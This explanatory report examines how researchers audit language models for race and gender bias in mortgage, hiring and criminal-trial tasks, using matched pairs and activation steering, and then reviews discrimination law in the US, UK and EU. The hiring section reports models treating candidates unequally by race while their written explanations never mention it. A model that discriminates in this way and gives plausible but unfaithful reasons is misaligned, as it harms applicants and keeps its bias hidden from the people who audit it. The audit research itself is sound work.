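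The gap also depends on which names are used. Llama's gap fell from 4.26 to 1.26 points when the researchers included slightly less gendered names. The added names must therefore have had an average gap of less than 1.26 points, even though most people would still recognise them as men's or women's names. The most gendered names may also be associated with a different age or social class, and the model could be responding to that.

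### Race in criminal trials

The two tests disagreed more sharply when Cyberey and colleagues asked models to convict or acquit imaginary defendants based only on something the defendant had said. One audit compared 500 statements in African American dialect with versions in mainstream White American English, and another used prompts that stated the defendant's race. For steering, the researchers derived one race direction from texts in the two dialects and a second from texts in which people wrote as members of different racial groups.

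| Model | Dialect | Stated race | Steering, dialect texts | Steering, identity texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | +3.21 | +2.69 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | +6.61 | +6.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | +2.25 | +1.75 |
| Saul-7B | +2.91 | −14.70 | +19.66 | +4.62 |

Stating that the defendant was Black lowered Llama's conviction rate by 14.44 percentage points, but steering the model one unit towards "Black" raised it by 3.21 points. The two methods had opposite effects on the conviction rate in all four models.

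Both results could be correct if the models compensate for bias when race is explicit but not when it is implicit. Sun and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3, whose safety training seemed to take effect only when the model represented "black" and "white" as races. But dialect also signals race without stating it, and it raised convictions only in Saul-7B, a model designed for legal texts. In the other three models, defendants who spoke African American dialect were convicted slightly less often.

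Cyberey and colleagues point out that the models often associated a sentence with a different group from the one on its label. Their method builds the direction from the model's own associations, which may explain the conflict. But the direction can then represent a stereotype that doesn't match how Black defendants in the test spoke. A court using one of these models would need to know how it treats those defendants.

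### Does agreement between directions make steering more valid?

The researchers argue that steering is more reliable because different race directions gave similar results, while different ways of signalling race in the text gave very different ones. In the trials, the two directions always agreed on whether steering towards "Black" raised convictions. This consistency helps an auditor who wants a repeatable measurement, but two measurements can also agree because they share the same error.

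Suppose a model's conviction score is 2 times the hostility of a statement plus 0 times the speaker's race. If the texts in both collections differ in hostility as well as race, the direction from one collection might be (0.8, 0.6), with race first and hostility second, and the direction from the other (0.6, 0.8). A step of 1 along the first raises the score by 1.2, and a step of 1 along the second raises it by 1.6. The two directions are very similar, and moving toward "Black" along either one raises the score, although race has no effect on it.

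Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a more general reason for caution. For a small step, the change in the output is approximately

change = α × J × v,

where v is the steering vector, α is the strength and J contains the rate at which each output changes with each activation. If J × w = 0 for some other vector w, then v and v + w have the same effect. There are usually many such vectors, so an auditor can't tell from the output alone which of them represents gender or race.

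One study compared steering vectors from two methods for five traits, such as politeness, in a Llama and a Qwen model. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed more than 120 degrees apart, yet their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This comparison is less informative if neither vector changed sentiment much, since two ineffective vectors would also look equivalent. The study didn't test race or gender, but its mathematical argument doesn't depend on the trait.

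Cyberey and colleagues separately checked whether steering had disturbed other information in the loan profiles by calculating how much of the variation in a model's predictions came from each of the other inputs. In Llama, credit history accounted for 33 percent without gender information, 34 percent under steering and 37 percent with names. This is somewhat reassuring, but adding the same vector to every profile could shift all the predictions equally without changing these percentages. Only the earlier step, which moves each profile to a neutral point, could have revealed an overlap between gender and credit history.

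Steering didn't always reveal more bias than the matched-pair audit. In a university admissions task, stating that an applicant was Black raised Qwen's acceptance rate by 3.18 points, while the two race directions gave slopes of only 0.88 and 0.14. For Llama, the two slopes had opposite signs (−0.15 and +0.25), but both were tiny. The researchers included this task partly to show that their method doesn't find large biases everywhere, but for Qwen the steering audit would have missed most of the effect of stated race.

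The evidence that steering is the more valid test is therefore weak. The credit results suggest that steering can point auditors to signals, such as names, that an audit with stated gender misses. The trial results show that an auditor can't treat the slope as the effect of race without checking it against actual changes to the case.

### Reversing mortgage approvals

For their mortgage audit, Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England compared 1,500 matched pairs of applications built from 15 typically Black names, 15 typically White names and a range of incomes, credit scores and loan sizes. Gemma-3-12B-IT gave the two applications different answers in only 22 pairs. It approved only the White applicant in 12 of them and only the Black applicant in 10, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.83, McNemar's test).

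The audit was large enough to measure the gap in approval rates precisely. The gap was 0.13 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.5 to +0.7. The model's confidence in its decisions was also almost the same for both groups, so the yes-or-no answers did not leave out a large difference just below the threshold for approval.

The result applies only to these names and instructions. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes another audit, in which Bowen, Price and colleagues stated each applicant's race. Models from three developers recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White applicants. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals.

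Tripathy and Buckmann ran the steering test on 100 pairs, of which the model had approved 32 under the White name. They tested intensities from 5 to 40, where 1 equals the average change in the activations when the name is changed. Nearly all 32 approvals became denials at an intensity of 40. The average change was only about 1 percent of the size of the activations, so an intensity of 40 added a vector about 40 percent as large as the activations. When the researchers changed the name itself in the full audit, only 12 of the 409 approvals for White applicants (3 percent) became denials.

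The average shift can be smaller than the shift for an individual applicant. If changing the name moves the activations by +3 along the direction for one applicant and by −1 for another, the average is only 1. An intensity of 5 might therefore be within the range of some real applications, but 40 is much harder to justify.

Tripathy and Buckmann took the difference between Black and White names at layer 46 and added it at layer 24, which reversed every approval at an intensity of only 10. They conclude that the later layers still contain a signal relevant to the decision. But the difference is much larger at layer 46, where its length is about 1,200, than at layer 24, where it is only beginning to grow. At an intensity of 10, the added vector has a length of about 12,000. Comparing the vectors from the two layers at the same intensity therefore doesn't separate the effect of the signal's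 content from the effect of its length.

The placebo test has the same problem, because the vectors from names of the same race were much shorter than the race vector. They were shorter largely because of averaging. When both names in each pair come from the same list, differences between individual names tend to cancel, while any consistent difference between Black and White names remains. The difference in length is therefore evidence that the models encode race, not that they rely on it.

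Steering in the opposite direction is a better control. When the researchers subtracted the race vector from approved applications with Black names, moving them towards the White average, few decisions changed. The subtracted vector had the same length, so length alone can't explain why steering towards "Black" caused so many denials.

But if the model had a hidden bias that associated Black names with a higher risk of default, steering rejected Black applicants towards the White average should also have helped them, and it produced few approvals. Steering rejected White applicants towards the Black average also had little effect. The researchers interpret this asymmetry as a hidden bias in one direction, but a dormant pathway that no real name activates could produce the same pattern.

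The other models make the asymmetry harder to interpret. In Qwen2.5-14B, the asymmetry reversed, and steering had the most effect on applications with Black names. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering in the sensitive layers made the output incoherent, and the model put less than half of its probability on the two permitted answers. All three models treated Black and White applicants almost equally in the matched-pair audit, so the asymmetry didn't correspond to a difference in their normal decisions.

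Tripathy and Buckmann also found that changing the instructions or adding a small amount of training could make Gemma favour White applicants. These results support their broader warning that a model can pass one audit and still become biased when its use changes. They don't show that the original model was already biased in the tested setting, or that strong steering can predict which changes will cause a problem.

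### Bias in realistic hiring

In hiring, by contrast, the matched-pair audit itself found large gaps. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave models real information technology résumés and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed only the name and pronouns to indicate race and gender. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, and they averaged the results across the four.

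The gaps were about 2 points or less when the prompt described the task simply. The researchers then made the task more realistic by adding an employer's name and a description of its culture, or by saying that only the top 10 percent of candidates should receive an interview. Gaps rose to as much as 12 points. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11 when the prompt described a job at Meta. The larger gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over White candidates and women over men.

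Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when giving yes-or-no answers for the job at Meta. The gap disappeared when the models had to explain their answers, but returned when the employer was highly selective. Changes of format have also changed the results of other audits. The gaps stayed about the same size when Meta's description of its culture no longer included passages about diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favour some groups.

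Part of the increase may come from stricter screening. With the simple prompt, the four open-weight models accepted between 86 and 95 percent of candidates, so few were close to rejection. With the realistic prompt, Mistral Small's acceptance rate fell from 87 to 40 percent. If more candidates were close to the new cutoff, the same preference for Black candidates would have changed more decisions. The audit still measures a real effect under stricter screening, but it doesn't show that the job description created the preference.

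### College affiliation and written explanations

Removing names and pronouns didn't guarantee equal treatment. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymous résumés saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. They paired two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, with two colleges that have mostly White students, Georgetown and Emory. The colleges in each pair were in the same region and had broadly comparable academic standing.

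The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Gaps reached 7.6 points in this experiment and another with a selective employer. A college also indicates prestige and academic focus, so this matched-pair audit can't by itself show that the models were responding to race.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written explanations for references to race and gender, and had GPT-4o review them as well. They found no such references, even in settings with clear gaps in interview rates. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning for 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. The reasoning never mentioned either.

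In one example, Claude accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker, although their résumés were otherwise identical. It described Williams's government experience as transferable to a technology company, but treated Baker's as a reason for doubt. Each explanation seems plausible by itself, so a reader would have to compare the two decisions to see the bias.

### Neutralising the signals

For the internal test, the researchers derived directions for race and gender from short invented scenarios, not from the résumés. They then moved every candidate to the same neutral point on each direction. For one direction, the calculation is

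h′ = h − (h · u − b)u,

where h is the list of activations, u is the direction with length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the average position is 4 for White candidates and 2 for Black candidates, b is 3, and every candidate moves to 3. They made this change at every layer and for every piece of text.

Plain erasure would instead move every candidate to 0, which may be far from any normal value. In early experiments, it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers. Using the midpoint keeps the model closer to how it normally operates. With this method, the gaps in the realistic hiring tests fell below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1 point.

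The method also reduced the gaps caused by college affiliation, even though the directions came from texts that signalled race in other ways. This result is where the internal test adds most to the audit, because it helps explain why the colleges affected the decisions. If the models had favoured Howard and Morehouse only for academic reasons, neutralising a race direction from unrelated texts should have had little effect. The reduction suggests that the colleges influenced the decisions through a signal that the models also use for race.

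Karvonen and Marks succeeded in transferring a direction, whereas Nguyen and Tan had difficulty transferring a race subspace between tasks. The two studies used different models and methods, so Karvonen and Marks's success doesn't mean that a direction will always transfer.

### Why removing a gap is stronger evidence than creating one

In the hiring study, the gap existed before anyone changed the activations. Two versions of a résumé, with different names or colleges, produced slightly different activations and, in some cases, different decisions. If giving both versions the same value on the race direction makes the decisions match, the difference along that direction probably helped cause the gap. This is evidence of reliance because the original difference came from ordinary résumé details.

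Steering that creates a gap supports a weaker conclusion. In the mortgage study, it showed that the model could respond to an unusually strong signal, but this doesn't establish how the model treated real applications. Without steering, the model had almost no gap for neutralising race to remove.

Removing a gap can still mislead if the intervention disrupts the whole decision. A model that rejected everyone would have no racial gap, as nearly happened when Nguyen and Tan applied their method to a bulleted list. An auditor therefore has to check the overall acceptance rate and the quality of the decisions. Karvonen and Marks report the following changes in the realistic setting:

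| Model | Acceptance before | Acceptance after | Change in general knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.48 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.11 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.10 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.71 points |

The evidence is clearest for Gemma-2 27B, whose acceptance rate and general knowledge hardly changed. For Gemma-3 12B, the intervention raised acceptance by 13.5 points. The researchers attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain the whole increase. If race and gender each caused a gap of 12 points and their effects added up, the most favoured group's acceptance rate would be 12 points above the average, so treating everyone like that group would raise acceptance by only 12 points. The intervention must have changed something else about how the model judged candidates.

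Using the midpoint doesn't guarantee normal activations either. Grant and colleagues tested three common kinds of intervention, including one that shifts activations by an average difference, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. They note that this can be harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, so the shift alone doesn't invalidate the hiring result. But it's another reason to compare the race direction with other directions of equal length, especially since removing random directions also reduced bias in one of Nguyen and Tan's tests.

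Reducing a gap is less informative when the researcher chooses the intervention for that purpose. Cook and Kazinnik used steering to reduce the interest rate differences they had found between Black and White mortgage applicants. Steering shrank the differences by about a third on average. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the average difference fell from 0.32 to 0.10 percentage points, and the number of pairs with different rates fell from 31 to 10 out of 197.

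They tried several steering strengths and kept the one that left the smallest difference. They also steered only one application in each pair, either the Black applicant's or the White applicant's. If a model charges Black applicants more, any vector that raises interest rates could reduce the difference when applied only to White applicants, even if it has nothing to do with race. Karvonen and Marks set the midpoint in advance and applied the same rule to everyone, so their result is better evidence that the model relied on the signal they neutralised.

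Race could still affect a model's decisions even if erasing the direction failed to remove the gap, because the direction might miss part of the signal. In Ahsan and Wallace's medical tests, erasing the apparent race features left most of the effect of stated race. The matched-pair result would still show that changing the input changed the decision.

Both the mortgage and hiring studies tested Gemma-3 12B. Steering suggested that the model had a hidden bias against Black mortgage applicants, whereas in hiring it favoured Black candidates when given realistic job details. Both findings may be correct, since mortgages and hiring are different tasks. But an employer who had used the mortgage steering test to predict the direction of bias in hiring would have got it wrong.

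Karvonen and Marks also explored whether internal signals in a simple test could predict how biased a model would become in a realistic one. Models seemed to develop larger gaps in the realistic test when more of the features that most affected their answers were related to race or gender. However, Karvonen and Marks had only a few models and many possible ways to analyse them, and they couldn't consistently predict which warnings against bias would fail.

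## What does discrimination law require a claimant to prove?

An applicant who is refused a job or a loan because of a model's score can usually choose between two kinds of claim. In a claim of disparate treatment, which Europeans call direct discrimination, the applicant must show that the employer or lender treated them worse because of a protected attribute such as race or sex. In a claim of disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, the applicant must show that a neutral practice harms one group more, and the defendant can then try to justify the practice. Since 2025 the US federal government has been abandoning disparate impact claims, so it now matters more whether a model's behaviour counts as disparate treatment or disparate impact.

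### Disparate treatment in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to refuse to hire someone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The usual test is but-for causation, meaning that the decision would have been different if the person's race or sex had been different. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer required women to pay 14.84 percent more than men into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The statistic was correct, but the Supreme Court ruled for the women because Title VII protects individuals, and many women do not outlive the average man. An employer therefore cannot defend a hiring model that uses sex by showing that sex makes its predictions more accurate.

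In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Court described the test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. This is close to the definition of reliance and to what an auditor does with a matched pair. The attribute doesn't have to be the only cause or even the main one. Effects in opposite directions also don't cancel out. According to the Court, an employer who fires a woman for being insufficiently feminine and a man for being insufficiently masculine doubles its liability. A model that favours Black applicants for half of its jobs and White applicants for the other half could therefore break the law in both halves, even if its average gap is zero.

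But-for causation also applies to section 1981, an 1866 law that protects the right to make contracts regardless of race. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), a Black entrepreneur claimed that race had influenced Comcast's refusal to carry his television channels. The Court held that claiming race had played some part in the decision was not enough.

Since 1991, Title VII has had an easier test, under which a claimant can win by proving that race was a "motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the decision. Suppose a model shortlists everyone who scores at least 70. It gives a Black applicant 62, and would have given the same file 66 under a White name. Race changed the score but not the decision, so a section 1981 claim would fail. Under Title VII, the applicant could argue that race was a motivating factor. But if the employer proves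 that it would have rejected the applicant anyway, the court can award only a declaration, limited injunctions and lawyers' fees. It cannot award damages or order the employer to hire the applicant.

Few claimants have direct evidence of the reason for a decision. *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973) therefore lets them begin with circumstances that suggest discrimination. In a typical hiring case, the claimant shows that they belonged to a protected group, were qualified, and were rejected, and that the employer went on looking for people with similar qualifications. The employer must then state a legitimate reason, and the claimant must prove that this reason is a pretext. An employer that uses a model can simply state that the applicant scored below the cut-off. The claimant then has to find out whether the score itself depended on race.

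Constitutional claims, which can be brought against public bodies such as a city police force or a state hospital, require proof of a discriminatory purpose. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the state gave veterans priority for civil service jobs, and more than 98 percent of its veterans were men. Legislators must have known that this would exclude women, but the Court upheld the law because they had not adopted it for that purpose.

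### What do "because of" and "intent" mean for a model?

Courts developed these tests in cases about human decision-makers. A model has no purpose in the sense that *Feeney* requires, and the employer who uses it may not know that it responds to race.

One view is that only people can intend to discriminate, so a court should look at what people did. Barocas and Selbst, in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), argue that disparate treatment therefore covers little of what goes wrong in data mining. That doctrine applies to a developer who supplies race as an input or deliberately hides its use, but not to one whose model learns a bias from old data. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein are more hopeful in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), pointing out that people choose the outcome a model predicts, its inputs and its training data, and that a court can examine these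 choices more easily than a manager's thoughts.

Another view is that causation is enough. The employer in *Manhart* bore women no ill will. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, and the Court held that a policy that treats the sexes differently on its face is disparate treatment whatever the motive. If a model lowers an applicant's score because of a Black name, and the employer adopts the score as its decision, race caused the decision. The weakness of this argument is that both employers knew their policies distinguished men from women, while an employer may not know that a model it bought infers sex from résumés.

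Other scholars look for a different basis in Title VII. Pauline Kim's *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) relies on a clause that forbids employers to "limit, segregate, or classify" people in ways that deprive them of opportunities because of race or sex. Kim argues that the clause applies to algorithms that sort people and does not require proof of a state of mind. Bornstein's *Antidiscriminatory Algorithms* (2018) treats a model trained on biased decisions as a form of stereotyping, which courts already count as disparate treatment.

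In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), which concerned discrimination against a military reservist, the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when an unbiased manager acts on reports from a biased supervisor who intended to harm the employee's job. A biased model presents a similar problem, but the ruling doesn't resolve it, because the model may have learned from thousands of past decisions by many managers, with no identifiable person who had that intent.

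The causal view seems to fit the wording of Title VII better, at least when the model responds to race itself. Ignorance becomes a weaker defence for an employer that has seen an audit that found such an effect and keeps using the model. *Feeney* doesn't clearly protect that employer, because the legislators in that case knew the effect of a neutral criterion, veteran status, while this employer would know that the criterion was not neutral. No Supreme Court decision settles the point.

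### Disparate impact in the United States

A claimant alleging disparate impact does not have to prove intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on general intelligence tests for its better jobs. According to the 1960 census, 34 percent of White men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the work.

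Congress wrote this kind of claim into Title VII in 1991. It has three steps:

- The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
- The employer shows that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
- If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that serves its needs with less impact.

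A claimant must normally identify the specific practice responsible, which would be hard with a model that combines thousands of inputs. But Title VII allows a court to treat a whole decision process as one practice if the claimant proves that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. A neural network seems to fit that exception well.

Good overall hiring or promotion results do not excuse a biased first stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 percent of Black candidates and 80 percent of White candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted 23 percent of Black candidates overall and 13.5 percent of White candidates. The Court still allowed Black candidates who had failed the test to sue. An employer whose model disproportionately screens out Black applicants therefore cannot rely on its recruiters to offset this by selecting more of the Black applicants who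 remain.

Many claims against models could fail at the second step. Barocas and Selbst observe that a model trained to predict job performance is job related almost by design, if it predicts well. Burrows (2026) is more confident about the existing law in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, argues that a résumé-scoring program is judged like any other screening device, by whether it measures what the job requires. Much then depends on what the model predicts, because agreement with past managers' choices is a poor measure of job performance if those managers were biased.

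The third step may help claimants more with models than it did with written tests. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke, Kim, Barocas and Hsu, 2024) explains that developers can usually train many models that are equally accurate but have different effects on different groups, and argues that companies should have to search for the less harmful ones.

Such a search raises a legal problem, because an employer that chooses a model for its racial results might be accused of disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done better. The Court held that this was unlawful without strong evidence that using the results would have made the city liable, but it accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. Comparing models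 before using any of them looks more like design than like throwing out results. Giving each race its own cut-off does not look like design, and the 1991 law forbids it for employment tests. An American employer therefore may not use separate cut-offs, even though Lipton and colleagues proved that they are the most accurate way of narrowing a gap.

Other federal laws don't set out the three steps. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act also allows impact claims, but it required "robust causality", so an unequal outcome alone is not enough. The Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which covers all kinds of lending, allows impact claims.

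### How large must the disparity be?

American courts and agencies use two main measures, which can give different results in the same case. Suppose a model shortlists 30 of 100 White applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants.

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. It compares the two selection rates:

0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67.

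A ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, so the model fails.

The other yardstick is statistical significance. The overall selection rate is 50 out of 200, or 0.25, so if race made no difference, the standard error of the gap would be

√[0.25 × 0.75 × (1/100 + 1/100)] = 0.061.

The gap of 0.10 is therefore about 1.6 standard errors. Courts usually look for two or three, following *Castaneda v. Partida* and *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, both from 1977. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 10 percent of the time, so by this standard the claimant has not shown a disparity.

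With the same selection rates but 150 applicants in each group, the gap would reach two standard errors, and the ratio would still be 0.67. In a large sample, the gap can exceed two standard errors even when the ratio is above four-fifths. If a model accepts 50 percent of 10,000 White applicants and 48 percent of 10,000 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.96, but the gap is 2.8 standard errors.

Under the Guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 may not count as adverse impact if the sample is small and the difference is not statistically significant. A ratio above 0.80 may count if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. The four-fifths rule is thus a rule of thumb for deciding which cases deserve attention, and passing it does not make a model lawful.

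The four-fifths rule does not apply to disparate treatment. In Kline and colleagues' study, the contact rate for Black names was 0.92 times the rate for White names, which passes the rule. But an employer that rejected even one of those applicants because of race still broke the law.

### Where federal policy stands in December 2026

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. It directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the change. An executive order cannot amend a statute, so the order's effect on each area of law depends on how much of that area rests on agency rules.

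Credit law has changed most. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, had recognised an "effects test" since 1977. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule, effective 21 July, that removes the test and states that ECOA does not allow impact claims. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it. Before the rule took effect, the bureau had already told Congress that its supervisors were looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Looking for evidence of intent is a poor way to find bias that nobody at the bank intended.

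The rule faces two lawsuits. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes the second, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed on 29 October. If the courts uphold the rule, a claimant who objects to a model for car loans or credit cards will have to prove disparate treatment under federal law. Mortgages are different because the Fair Housing Act covers them too.

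In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed removing its 2013 rules on disparate impact in housing without replacing them. HUD's stated reason, as quoted by the housing advocacy group NLIHC, is that courts, not agencies, should interpret this kind of liability. The proposal cannot undo *Inclusive Communities*, so a borrower could still bring a disparate impact claim over a mortgage model. But HUD now prioritizes intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, so borrowers may have to bring disparate impact cases themselves.

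The central document for employment is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion issued on 9 June 2026 by the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that gives legal advice to the rest of the executive branch. The opinion concludes that the EEOC's approach is unconstitutional because it pressures employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. The Office reads the law as allowing disparate-impact claims only as a way to expose practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

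The Office would change each of the three steps. Claimants would have to prove from the start that the specific practice caused the disparity. Employers would need to show only that the practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures would count as job related unless the claimant proved otherwise. An alternative would have to be equally effective, including in cost, and the employer would win any reasonable dispute about its effectiveness. An employer could presumably refuse a fairer model because it was a fraction of a percentage point less accurate.

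This reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the company lost despite a finding that it had no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of intent, since the company introduced its new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. The reading is also hard to square with the 1991 law, whose declared purposes include restoring the concept of business necessity used in *Griggs*. Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026) summarises an essay in which Pauline Kim and Johnson argue that the Office misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute. But the Supreme Court may be sympathetic to the Office. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it narrowed a similar part of the Voting Rights Act to cases that support a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

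The opinion binds the EEOC but not the courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that it neither amends Title VII nor ends disparate-impact claims by private individuals or under state law. The EEOC has dropped disparate-impact theory from its enforcement work and is withdrawing its guidance. It plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. Other agencies could keep using the Guidelines, and courts could still treat the four-fifths rule as a convenient measure.

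Patients have lost more legal protection than job applicants. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers hospitals and other recipients of federal money, forbids only intentional discrimination. Agencies added rules against disparate impact, but since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) only the government has been able to enforce those rules. The Justice Department rescinded its disparate impact rules in December 2025, and the health department did the same in 2026, as KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes. A patient harmed by a hospital's model cannot bring a private disparate impact claim under Title VI in the government's place, though a job applicant can under Title VII.

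### State laws

Many states have their own discrimination laws, which federal agencies cannot rewrite. According to Leung (2026), California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York still recognise disparate impact in lending. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare. They promised to keep enforcing civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

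Massachusetts has already applied disparate-impact law to a lending model. In July 2025, its attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state objected, among other things, that the company's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the company could have justified using that rate.

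Some states have extended their laws to cover models directly. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have covered automated decision systems and defined a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, or to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. A national employer could therefore still lose in state court if it stops checking its model for disparate impact because federal agencies have lost interest.

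### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe and the UK

The European Union's equality directives and Britain's Equality Act 2010 make a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the defendant shows that the rule is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving a legitimate aim (in Britain, a "proportionate" means). A defendant generally cannot justify direct discrimination, except on grounds of age or in narrow cases such as a genuine job requirement. If a court classified a lender's use of an input as direct discrimination, the lender could no longer defend the input as useful.

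Intent matters less in Britain than in the United States. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she swam free and he paid 75 pence. The council had meant to help people on low incomes, but the House of Lords held by three votes to two that the council had directly discriminated against Mr James, because he would have swum free but for his sex.

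The burden of proof is also lighter, because once a claimant proves facts from which a court could conclude that discrimination occurred, the defendant must prove that it did not. The claimant must still establish those facts first, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), and a poor outcome is not enough. But an opaque system can help the claimant. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish company earned on average 6.85 percent less than men, and nobody outside management could tell how the company set individual pay. The European Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove that its system did not discriminate. A court could apply the same reasoning to a model that the employer cannot explain.

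In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that a claimant in an indirect discrimination case does not have to explain why a practice disadvantages a group. Ethnic minority civil servants had passed a promotion test at about 40 percent of the rate of White candidates, and nobody knew why. A claimant could therefore challenge a model's results without finding a signal for race inside it. The employer could still try to justify using the model or show that a particular candidate failed for another reason.

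### When does a proxy count as the attribute itself?

Technical definitions of a proxy depend on the strength of an association or on a causal diagram. Courts have mostly looked at why someone used the proxy, or at how exactly it matches the protected group.

Deliberately using a proxy for race or gender is disparate treatment in the United States and direct discrimination in Europe. Oklahoma once required voters to pass a literacy test but exempted anyone whose ancestors could vote in 1866, before Black Americans had gained that right. In *Guinn v. United States* (1915), the Supreme Court struck down the exemption even though its wording did not mention race. A bank that used postcodes in order to exclude Black borrowers would also be liable if a claimant could prove that purpose.

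Without such a purpose, American law usually treats the proxy as a separate characteristic. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before he would have qualified for a pension. Pension rights depended on years of service, which tend to rise with age, but the Court held that acting on years of service is different from acting on age. The Court left open the case of an employer who uses pension status because it assumes that those employees are old. This reasoning suggests that the 3.5 points of extra risk in the bank's postcode model are a matter for disparate impact, since nobody at the bank chose the postcode for its link to race. But the training algorithm gave the postcode weight only because of that link. Whether a court would attribute this to the bank is the same unsettled question about intent.

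In Europe, a criterion that exactly matches a protected trait can amount to direct discrimination even if the claimant shows no discriminatory purpose. The criterion in *James* was pension age, which was set differently for each sex. In *Dekker* (1990), the European Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. The criterion need not affect all women, since most are not pregnant at any given time. The US Supreme Court had held in *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976) that a benefits plan could exclude pregnancy because the people it still covered included women as well as men. Congress overruled that result for pregnancy two years later but left the Court's general approach to proxies in place.

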